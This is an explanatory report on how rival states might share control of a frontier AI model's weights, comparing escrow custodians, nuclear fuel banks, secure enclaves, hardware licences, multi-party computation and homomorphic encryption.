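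Commercial contracts offer little compensation if the custodian fails. Escrow London limits its liability to one year's fees, and Escode quotes £1,400 to £1,850 a year for ordinary storage. On those terms, a custodian that let someone steal a model worth hundreds of millions would owe less than £2,000. Custodians can also be sold. In January 2026 NCC Group (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced the sale of Escode to investment funds managed by TDR Capital. The sale probably didn't matter to most of Escode's customers, but B and C would care a great deal about who bought the custodian of their model.

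### What exists so far

Very few custody arrangements for model weights are designed for rivals. Several firms sell "AI escrow", and Escode's version covers weights, but these contracts protect customers whose supplier fails. Codekeeper advertises its service with the example of Builder.ai, which became insolvent in 2025 and left customers to work out how to keep their apps running. Codekeeper also acknowledges that standard escrow agreements don't usually cover weights. Ryan and Sweet, who work for an escrow firm, argue that a language model is ultimately code running on a computer, so an agreement can include it along with its data. That is true of storage, but it leaves open what would stop the escrow agent from using the model.

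Slack, the workplace messaging company, has come closer to an arrangement between parties that want to hide things from each other. It runs outside companies' models in what it calls an escrow cloud account. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Escrow VPC for LLM serving*, the model's maker cannot see Slack's customer data and Slack cannot see the weights. However, Slack and its suppliers want to do business with each other, and either can sue if the other cheats.

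The closest policy proposal to this is "model locking", from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, so researchers could train and test the model but could not deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body granted a key. The body could then delay A, but B and C would not be guaranteed access, because the purpose is to slow deployment.

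Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose escrow between states, but with money, chips or other assets as the deposit instead of weights. The United States would forfeit the deposit if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. However, a government could behave well until it got its deposit back and then attack. One solution they consider is to leave chips abroad indefinitely while the United States uses them remotely. The right amount is also hard to set, because a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it now.

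Some engineers would replace the custodian with sealed chips. A standard published in September 2026 ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). No public agreement yet places a frontier model with a neutral custodian on behalf of rival states.

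### A bank for nuclear fuel

States have made such an agreement about uranium. A country that buys reactor fuel abroad has to worry that its suppliers will cut it off. It could enrich its own uranium, but the same technology can produce material for bombs. President Eisenhower proposed an international bank of fissionable material in 1953 (Arms Control Association, 2015), and a bank of reactor fuel opened in Kazakhstan in October 2019. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which could power a large city for three years.

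The bank is a last resort. Under the IAEA's criteria, a member state can apply only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel anywhere else. It must have a full inspection agreement and a finding that it has not diverted nuclear material, and the agency's Board of Governors must not be considering any inspection problem in that country. The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking and promises to use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement.

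So a buyer gets fuel without the means of making it. The nearest equivalent for A's model would be a custodian that answered B's and C's queries if A stopped doing so, but never gave them the weights. B and C would keep needing new answers, as a buyer keeps needing fuel, so the custodian would keep some control over what they did next.

The custodian of a model would have a harder job than the IAEA, though. The agency has no power stations, so it gains nothing by using the uranium itself, and its uranium does not become obsolete when newer batches are enriched. It also needs only a modest reserve, because countries normally buy fuel on the open market, and Russia and the United States keep reserves too. If A had the only model of its kind and cut off B and C, the custodian would have to meet their entire demand.

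The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that, according to the plant that stores the fuel, no country had asked for it since 2019. The bank may deter suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the market may work well enough that nobody needs the bank. Nobody knows yet whether the agency would supply a country that powerful members of its board disliked. Those members could try to block a sale by raising an inspection problem, since a case before the board is enough to disqualify the buyer.

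### The Clipper chip

The American government had less success persuading people to trust its custodians. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had developed to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police with legal authority listen in. Every chip had its own key. The government would split a copy of each key in two and give one half to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury. Investigators with the right authorisation could obtain both halves.

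Both custodians answered to the same president as the NSA and the federal police, so having two was less of a safeguard than it looked. Americans who feared government surveillance had little reason to trust them, and foreign companies had even less. The NSA also kept the encryption method secret, so independent researchers could not examine it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, and by 1996 the chip was defunct.

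Distrust of the custodians probably hurt the scheme most, although Blaze's discovery also meant that the scheme could not reliably give the police what they wanted. Customers also lost little by refusing it, because free software already offered strong encryption without escrow. B is in a similar position if it can train its own rival model. C has no such alternative, so it might have to accept a custodian it distrusts.

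### Keeping thieves out

Even a custodian that everyone trusted could lose the weights to a thief. Escrow makes theft easier in one respect, because it creates another copy to steal. If A's data centre and the custodian's vault each had an independent 10% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 19%.

The most detailed public account of weight theft is a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for it. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover, and finds real-world precedents for the vast majority. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system can probably keep out.

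| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much effort by an attacker they are meant to withstand. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but they rarely mount top-priority operations, which involve dedicated teams and research on a single target. A model that could decide the balance of power would surely justify a top-priority operation, so the custodian would need SL5.

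The developers themselves apparently fall short of that. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies "do not have security that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing" their models (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This is one expert's judgement, given without published test results, but Irving had worked at an institute that examines these companies' models. From January 2027 an Illinois law will require large developers to protect their weights against theft (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). A separate custodian would need a similar duty, and probably a far larger budget than any escrow firm has.

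A custodian that only stores weights has one advantage over a developer, because it can disconnect them from every network. RAND assumes that companies can't do this because customers use their models all day. But the escrow firms' daily automatic updates need a connection, and checking the model requires running it, so a more isolated deposit is likely to be older and less tested.

The custodian's staff are another risk. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant threat, and if the custodian hired from all three states to reassure them, all three governments could put its staff under pressure. A theft could also stay hidden, since according to RAND most advanced intruders go undetected for years.

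### The host state

RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign thieves, but RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A host government may not need to steal the weights, because it can order the custodian to hand them over. Ordinary escrow contracts already allow for government intervention. Escrow London's template releases the agent from its obligations if a new law makes them illegal. If A hosted the custodian, A's parliament could therefore cancel B's and C's rights by passing such a law.

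The US government recently showed how quickly a government can do something similar. In September 2026 the White House ordered American AI companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Butcher reports that the White House had reversed the decision by 11 October, after British lobbying. The companies were providing access for safety testing, not acting as escrow agents, but even one of America's closest allies depended on the White House for that access.

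The IAEA tried to reduce this risk by treaty. Its agreement with Kazakhstan specifies that the agency owns the uranium, sets out both sides' rights and exempts the bank from taxes, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. But Kazakh authorities remain responsible for the site's security. The agency also needed a transit agreement with Russia to move the fuel (Dalton, 2015, *IAEA Governors Asked To Approve Kazakhstan LEU Bank Agreement*), so its customers depend on Russia as well as Kazakhstan.

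Weights are easier to transport than uranium, and a custodian that only stored them could work almost anywhere. A custodian that ran the model for B and C would need a large data centre, with the chips and electricity to match. Few countries could host one, and several of those are rivals in AI themselves. The custodian could hold only an encrypted file, with the key split among the three states. This would weaken the host's position but bring back the danger of deadlock.

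A small neutral country would be less likely to exploit the model, but also less able to defend it. Patell and Guest worry that a state with powerful AI could take its deposit back by force. Their partial remedy is for the custodian to destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack. An attacker that wanted its chips or money back would then lose them, and B couldn't seize A's weights. But if A attacked, it would still have its own copy at home, so destroying the deposit would help A by cutting off B and C.

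## Hardware that runs a shared model only on agreed terms

A, B and C could put the weights in an enclave instead of relying on a custodian. An enclave is a part of a chip designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside it. The three would agree on a program beforehand, and each could check that the enclave was running it before sending anything in.

### An enclave session from start to finish

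Suppose the machine is in A's data centre, A will supply the weights, and B wants to ask questions that A must not read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a session works, based on a test of a Google model.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops.

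Before A or B sends anything confidential, the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character. B sends a fresh random number with its request, and the chip includes that number in the signed statement, so A cannot pass off an old attestation as a new one. The attestation also contains an encryption key made inside the enclave, which lets B set up a connection that ends there.

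From a fingerprint alone, B would learn only that the machine runs some fixed program. To find out which one, B needs the source code and a way of compiling it that gives everybody exactly the same file. B, or somebody B trusts, can then compile the program, work out its fingerprint and compare it with the one the chip signed. A single honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing the mismatch.

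If the fingerprints match, A sends the weights and B sends its questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, delivers the output to the recipients they chose, and shuts down. A may want to hide some of its code from B to protect trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each party black out passages of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

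Attestation also eases B's worry that A will give it a weaker model than it paid for. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, says an outsider can confirm that a given model produced a given answer. B would therefore find out if A swapped the agreed model for another, but not whether A had kept a better one for itself.

### What the parties still have to trust

The only privilege the enclave's host keeps is the ability to turn it off. B's questions stay private during a session, but A, as the host, can end the session at any time.

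B also has to assume that the host and the chip's manufacturer will not work together against it. The manufacturer vouches for every chip's signature, so a dishonest manufacturer could vouch for a fake. It also keeps the lowest layers of the chip's software secret, so B cannot compile and check them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because those layers are the same for every customer, and an operator therefore cannot use them to single out a victim. The layers above are open to inspection, but a flaw in any of them could still undo the protection.

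Even a perfect enclave does not control what the model reveals in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that models inside enclaves can leak one party's confidential material to another through their outputs. Suppose B and C each supplied secret intelligence reports and asked the model what they had in common. The chip would hide the reports from A, but the answer to C might quote B's. Duddu and He reduced such leaks by retraining the model and adding a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. The parties would also have to agree on the monitor.

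### A rehearsal and a first real test

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The institute wanted to test Anthropic's model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights secret. The trial used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's test.

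Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that each side first published a made-up version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the same small evaluation.

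The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but not that either would risk a real secret this way. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that risking a real secret was the milestone that mattered. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the full design of the model. The trial also used a tiny model. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and the pattern of traffic between them might reveal something about the model even if nobody can read the traffic.

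Google DeepMind took the next step with a test that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. This time both sides had secrets to protect. Google supplied the unpublished weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The prompts were also unpublished, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

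The evaluators accepted terms that B probably would not. Google owned the model and the cloud in which it ran, and Google's service checked and signed the attestation. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code. Some of Google's code for running the model stayed closed because replacing it with open code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and went ahead, which was reasonable because the worst outcome was a spoiled set of test questions, whereas B would be sending in its weapons research.

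An evaluation is also a short job that ends with a score, while B would want to use the model every day for years. The large cloud companies do not yet sell enclaves for such everyday use of their main models. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered enclaves to businesses querying models through them.

### The cost in speed

Encrypting memory takes surprisingly little time. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) compared the speed of Meta's Llama 2 models inside enclaves with their speed on ordinary machines.

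| Hardware | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|
| One CPU (general-purpose processor) | Under 10% less output, under 20% longer wait for each word fragment |
| Two linked CPUs | Overhead of about 12–24% |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU (AI chip) | 4–8% less output, shrinking as the workload grows |

A state that lost 8% of its output could make up for it with about 9% more chips. That is a small burden compared with the others that distrust creates, so the slowdown is unlikely to decide whether A, B and C use enclaves.

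The result for two CPUs is a reason for some caution. Part of the extra overhead comes from encrypting data that moves between processors, and a frontier model moves a lot of data between many chips. Google's trial used a single GPU, so the 4–8% figure may not hold for large clusters, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step.

### Permission that runs out

An enclave can enforce the terms of a session, but by itself it gives B and C no say over what A does with the rest of its data centre. Some proposals would require the chips to get new permission at regular intervals.

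In his essay *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested fitting industrial AI hardware with a small trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies should have no military ties. The signatures would not name particular machines, so the signatories could not approve one machine without approving all of them.

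Buterin wanted the bodies to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI began to look dangerous. The all-or-nothing rule would also matter to rivals, because A could not get its own data centres exempted, and nobody could shut down only C's. Buterin worried that governments would exempt their armed forces from a purely legal shutdown. He also called his own proposal a stopgap, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

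Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. A "flexHEG" device would be a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor, through which all data to and from the AI chip would pass. The second processor could report on what the chip was doing or block it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part, adds that the device should be able to disable the AI chip permanently.

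With such devices, A could send its model to B's data centre without giving B an ordinary copy. A would encrypt the weights so that only particular devices could decrypt them. B could then query the model privately for as long as it liked, but could not copy it, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. It would address most of B's complaints about query access, because A could neither read B's questions nor cut B off. It would help C less, because C has few computers to run the model on.

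The same hardware could provide either access that A cannot take back or access that lapses. For access that lapses, Petrie and colleagues propose licences with an expiry date. They explain that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so the owner can block an order to stop. But if the chip needs regular messages to keep running, blocking them only makes it stop sooner.

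A licence gives a party worried about head starts much more protection than a split decryption key, because the licence needs continued agreement, whereas key holders cannot change their minds once enough of them have agreed to decrypt the weights. If B discovered in March that A was secretly training a successor to the shared model, it could withhold its signature in April. The interval between renewals limits how long A can continue, to a week in Buterin's scheme and to about three months in the flexHEG study's main example.

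A lapsed licence stops only the chips that need one, so anyone who had copied the weights to ordinary hardware could keep using the model.

### Refusing to sign

There is also a difference in what happens when the parties stop cooperating: a split key leaves the file locked without affecting anything else, whereas an unsigned licence stops the chips. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a dispute or a clerical error. The chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be 79%.

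Deliberate refusals are more worrying, because a signatory could keep everyone's computers shut down until it got what it wanted. C would be well placed to do this, since it has the fewest chips and would lose the least from a shutdown. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, describes a worse case. A state that had secretly found a way to run its own chips without permission could refuse to sign and so switch off its rivals' computers when they most needed them. From outside, the refusal might look like an ordinary disagreement about the rules.

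One remedy is to let some of the signatories extend the existing permission when they cannot all agree on new rules. In the example above, if any two of the three bodies could do this, the yearly chance of an accidental stoppage would drop to about 1.5%. But two states acting together could still refuse to extend the permission unless the third met their demands. If a single signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The others could request attestations of which rules its chips were following, but the state could claim that any chips missing from the results had been lost in transit.

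Another remedy is to allow some basic uses that no one can switch off, such as small computations or running models that the signatories have already approved. A refusal would then halt research while hospitals and businesses carried on. According to the study, this would be very hard to build into early devices, partly because nobody could reliably correct mistakes in the basic rules later.

The study also considers keeping the veto on purpose. Advanced AI affects every country, so perhaps its development should require the consent of all major countries. A state falling behind could use its veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. C would gain more from this than from almost any other form of access, which makes it harder to see why A would agree.

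The study's answer is a simple model of two rival blocs. It sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Neither bloc gains by cheating if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends heavily on how much A wants to dominate, which B and C can only guess. In the model, chips that enforce rules may also produce a less stable agreement than chips that only report violations, because when a cheat breaks free of the rules, its rivals' chips are still bound by them and the rivals may need some time to catch up.

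### Whoever has the building has the machine

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) recounts how researchers with physical access to machines have repeatedly defeated their enclave protections. Intel and AMD designed their current cloud enclaves mainly to protect customers from other software on the same machine, including the cloud company's own, and not to withstand active tampering with the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards sacrificing enclaves' physical resistance for speed, so that customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines.

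This is a sensible bargain for a bank that rents computers from Google, because Google would lose a great deal of business if its staff tampered with them. In the three-state case, A guards the machine, and its engineers could work on it for months with nobody watching to get at B's questions inside. Moving the machine to B's data centre would give B the same opportunity to get at the weights.

An ordinary attestation does not identify who hosts the machine. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to prove which data centre the machine is in. This helps a customer who trusts one cloud company and wants to be sure of dealing with it. It does not help B, which already knows that the machine is in A's data centre and is worried for that reason.

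According to the flexHEG study, the first enclosures would probably not resist a state that has unlimited time with them, so the study proposes inspections as well as stronger enclosures. An international body would keep a register of the chips and check a random sample for tampering. Early sites might depend largely on locks, cameras and seals that show if someone has opened them. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding sensors that wipe the machines' memory if someone breaks in.

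Seals and cameras let B detect tampering after it happens and then retaliate. This may deter A from training a successor on thousands of doctored chips, since such a project takes months and inspectors have many chances to notice. It is much weaker against theft of the weights, because detecting the theft does not reverse it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that extracting a model may require compromising only one device.

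### Who makes the chips

The main enclaves for cloud CPUs come from Intel and AMD, according to Chrapek and colleagues, and the trials above used Nvidia's enclaves for AI chips. All three companies are American. An enclave's security depends on the manufacturer and the host not colluding, but if both are in A's territory, A's government can order them to. Using the same secret layers of software for every customer also gives little protection, because an intelligence service that could read everyone's enclaves would not need to single anyone out.

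The flexHEG study treats this danger as serious, citing the long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. It favors either an open design that experts from all sides have reviewed line by line or one they have drawn up together, with a stated reason for every choice.

States that could not manage even that might each build part of the device. Everything would pass through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A third party could trust the result without building anything, as long as it believed that the two blocs would not conspire. In the study's illustrative figures, the cost of the security parts rises from 5% to 10%. Each bloc could also build the enclosures around the other's chips, which would give it a motive to make them strong. But neither could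 safely let the other build its only security processor, because a hidden flaw in the licence system might let the builder shut down its computers.

Somebody would also have to monitor the factories. The study proposes cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and random allocation of finished chips to buyers so that nobody could arrange to receive a doctored batch. Inspectors would thoroughly examine perhaps one device in a thousand. They would have a 63% chance of catching at least one doctored device if a manufacturer slipped in 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if it slipped in a single one, which might be all a thief needed. In that case, security would depend almost entirely on the other safeguards.

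None of this hardware is ready for such a task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review from April, concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors could rely on them. Petrie and colleagues thought that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. Even then, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. In the three-state case, most of those chips would probably belong to A.

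## Running a model on secret-shared weights

The three states would not have to trust a chip maker or the building's owner if no machine ever held the readable weights. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input hidden. A, B and C would split every weight into shares, much as Shamir's method splits a key, but they would run the model directly on the shares and never recombine them.

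### Arithmetic on shares

Suppose one of the weights is 5. Whoever splits it picks two shares at random, say 4 and 9, and chooses the third so that all three add up to 5 modulo 11. The third share is 3, because 4 + 9 + 3 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. A gets the 4, B gets the 9 and C gets the 3. Even if A and B pool their shares, they learn nothing about the weight, because each of its eleven possible values matches one possible value of C's share.

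To double the weight, each state doubles its own share. A now has 8, B has 18, which is 7 modulo 11, and C has 6. These add up to 21, which is 10 modulo 11, or twice the original weight of 5. The states did this without sending any messages or learning the weight. They can add two hidden numbers just as easily, with each state adding its share of one to its share of the other.

Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and a model does it constantly, because it multiplies its weights by numbers that come from the user's question. Suppose B asks a private question that includes the number 6, which it splits into 2 for A, 7 for itself and 8 for C. The right answer is 5 × 6 = 30, or 8 modulo 11. But if each state multiplies its own two shares, they get 8, 63 and 24, which add up to 95, or 7 modulo 11.

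The result is wrong because most of the product is missing. To multiply one sum of three numbers by another, we have to multiply every number in the first by every number in the second, which makes nine products. Each state can work out only one of them alone. The states also have to multiply A's 4 by B's 7, for example, but neither state knows the other's number. They therefore have to exchange messages without revealing their shares.

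*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a common shortcut, giving each holder two of the three shares. A would hold 4 and 9, B would hold 9 and 3, and C would hold 3 and 4, with the shares of the question dealt out the same way. At least one state can then compute each of the nine products. The states divide the work and get totals of 10 for A, 2 for B and 7 for C. These add up to 19, which is 8 modulo 11, the correct answer.

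But each state now has only one share of the result and needs two for the next multiplication, so each sends its share to a neighbour. Before sending it, each state adds a random number to its share, with the three numbers chosen to cancel out. Without these numbers, the messages could reveal something about the hidden values.

### The steps that cost most

The holders can bundle the messages for millions of multiplications, so multiplying a whole table of weights takes only one round of messages. Other steps take many rounds. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), an audit of 62 systems for running language models on hidden data, explains that an ordinary computer spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers, while under MPC the steps between those multiplications take longest.

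Softmax is one of these steps. It turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and a language model uses it to set how heavily each earlier word counts. A computer normally finds the largest score, subtracts it from all the scores, raises the constant e to the power of each result, and divides each of these powers by their total. This is easy if the computer can see the scores. But a share looks equally random whether the number behind it is large or small, so the holders need several rounds of messages to find out which of two scores is larger.

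They also need a substitute for the exponential, because they can only add and multiply with shares. Dong and colleagues divide the exponent by 32, add 1 and square the result five times. For e to the power −2, this gives 0.127 instead of the true 0.135. Each squaring multiplies hidden numbers, so it takes another round of messages.

Softmax isn't always the slowest of these steps. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, timed an earlier system called Sigma on several small language models. On one called BERT-base, softmax took about 22% of the running time. On a larger one, GPT-Neo, another non-linear step called GELU took twice as long as softmax, and rounding took longer still. (MPC works with whole numbers, so the holders have to drop surplus digits after they multiply.)

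Many researchers therefore change the model to suit the cryptography. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, only seven run the original model exactly. An approximation can be harmless. PUMA's scores on standard language tests, for example, stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's. But the three states would have to test each approximation on the abilities they care about, since a model that still classifies sentences well may have become worse at designing drugs.

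### A say over every query

Unlike the holders of a split key, the states would keep control for as long as the model runs, because they have to cooperate to produce every word of its answers. If B caught A secretly training a successor, B could stop taking part immediately instead of waiting for a licence to expire. Each state could also buy or build its own machines and write its own software, as long as all three followed the same published protocol, so they wouldn't need a chip maker to vouch for any of it.

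A would not see B's questions either. But Das and colleagues point out that even a system that hides both questions and weights can reveal the length of a text and the amount of traffic. A might notice that B had started sending hundreds of long documents a day and infer something about what B was doing.

Reuel and colleagues suggest that MPC or homomorphic encryption could let several parties govern a model together. No one seems to have demonstrated this publicly since. Researchers have instead mostly worked on letting a customer use a company's model without showing the company the customer's questions. The company may also want to hide its weights from the customer, but it still has them itself.

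PUMA comes closest to what the states need, because its three computers hold only shares of the weights. But the model's owner supplies those shares and can keep a complete copy. In the published test, all three computers were rented from one company, Alibaba Cloud, so the test measured speed and accuracy, not whether rivals could work together this way.

The arrangement would also be awkward for C, which needs its own machines to keep up with A's and B's. PUMA stores each share of a number in 64 bits, and each holder keeps two shares. A model with 7 billion weights would therefore take up about 112 gigabytes at each site, compared with 14 gigabytes for an ordinary copy at 16 bits per weight. If C rented the extra capacity from A, A could have physical access to both C's shares and its own, and together those shares make up the whole model.

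### Who has to be honest

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy participant. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Malicious parties may also break the rules, for example by sending false numbers.

A party can spoil a result by misreporting its share even slightly. In the doubling example, suppose A claims that its new share is 9 instead of 8. The shares then add up to 22, or 0 modulo 11, and B and C have no reason to doubt the result because they never see A's calculation. A could ruin months of B's research this way while appearing to cooperate. In some protocols, a party that sends false numbers can also learn secrets that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

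Protocols with malicious security include checks that catch false numbers but add a lot of work. Only four of the 62 systems in the audit by Das and colleagues cover malicious parties, while 55 assume semi-honest ones and three are unclear. Assuming semi-honest parties makes sense for a hospital that uses a large cloud company's model, because the company has little to gain from corrupting the answers and would lose customers if anyone found out. It makes much less sense for A, B and C, who are considering cryptography because they expect one another to cheat.

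Many protocols also assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the parties follow the rules. With three holders, at most one can be dishonest. Dong and colleagues promise security only if at most one of the three works against the others and that one is semi-honest. Because each holder has two of the three shares, any two can put the weights back together.

The states could avoid this by keeping one share each, as in the first example, where A and B learned nothing by pooling what they held. But they would then need slower methods to compute the missing products. Systems assume an honest majority partly to run faster. For a model of about 7 billion parameters, Das and colleagues list 164 seconds per token (the word fragment a language model produces at each step) for PUMA, which uses three holders. They list 832 seconds for BumbleBee, which is designed for two parties who do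 not trust each other and have no third party to help. The two systems ran on different machines, so the lack of a third party explains only part of the difference.

Some faster systems use two computing parties and a dealer who prepares random numbers for them in advance. These numbers hide the rest of the data, so a dealer who colluded with either party could uncover what the other was trying to protect. The states would have to find a dealer they all trusted, which is much the same problem as finding a custodian.

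### Measured speeds

In 2023, PUMA became the first MPC system to run a language model with 7 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA-7B. Dong and colleagues reported a speed of about five minutes per token. In their detailed results, with an eight-token prompt, the first new token took 200 seconds and the second took another 164. They used three servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, on a fast network with a round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds.

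By June 2026, FuseFSS could run a slightly larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a 64-token text in 10.6 seconds, with one modern GPU for each of the two computing parties. This looks like a nearly twentyfold improvement in three years. It is also well below the hundreds of seconds per token that Duddu and He, as late as September 2026, gave as usual for cryptographic methods.

This comparison makes the newer system look faster than it is, though, because the 10.6 seconds leaves out the dealer's work. That work took another 6.6 seconds and produced 160 gigabytes of random material, which the parties can use only once. Even without the dealer's time, a few paragraphs of output (500 tokens) would take about an hour and a half, and would use up 80 terabytes of this material. Ma and colleagues also assume semi-honest parties and treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise. Their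 figure may therefore not include the time needed to hide the weights, which is the protection A, B and C need most.

When they ran Sigma, a 2024 system, on the same hardware and text, it took 12.5 seconds. FuseFSS was therefore about 17% faster on this model, and up to 50% faster on some smaller ones. Much of the remaining improvement since PUMA must come from better chips and different assumptions. Das and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Cryptographic advances contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but no paper's main speed-up came from them alone. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had published results that could fairly be compared.

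Distance between the parties also slows the computation, because they have to wait for each other's messages. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, a model with only about 110 million parameters, in 1.15 seconds. They estimated that it would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a wider one with a four-millisecond round trip. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of messages. Across the Atlantic, where a round trip takes roughly 70 milliseconds, the parties would spend more than a minute waiting, even though BERT-base is less than a seventieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

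A, B and C could shorten the wait by putting their machines side by side. But if the machines were all in A's data centre, A would have physical access to all the shares, and the states would again rely on locks and inspectors.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, the main alternative to MPC, allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. B could encrypt a question, send it to A's data centre and decrypt the answer. Since there is only one message in each direction, the distance between them hardly matters. However, the arithmetic is very slow, because encrypted numbers take up much more space than ordinary ones and each multiplication adds noise, so the computer has to refresh the numbers before the noise corrupts the answer.

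He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ENSI*, tested this approach on a model with 700 million parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens, using a 32-core processor and one Nvidia A100 GPU. The times they list for each step add up to about 16 minutes per token, averaged over a batch of 32 inputs. It is unclear whether this covers all sixteen of the model's layers or only one. If it covers only one, the total would be over four hours. They too assume that everyone follows the protocol.

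The model also had to be unusual, with weights that are all −1, 0 or 1, so that the server can apply them by adding and subtracting. It also uses a simpler function in place of softmax. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, a model of this kind scored 65.9% under encryption and 71.7% without it.

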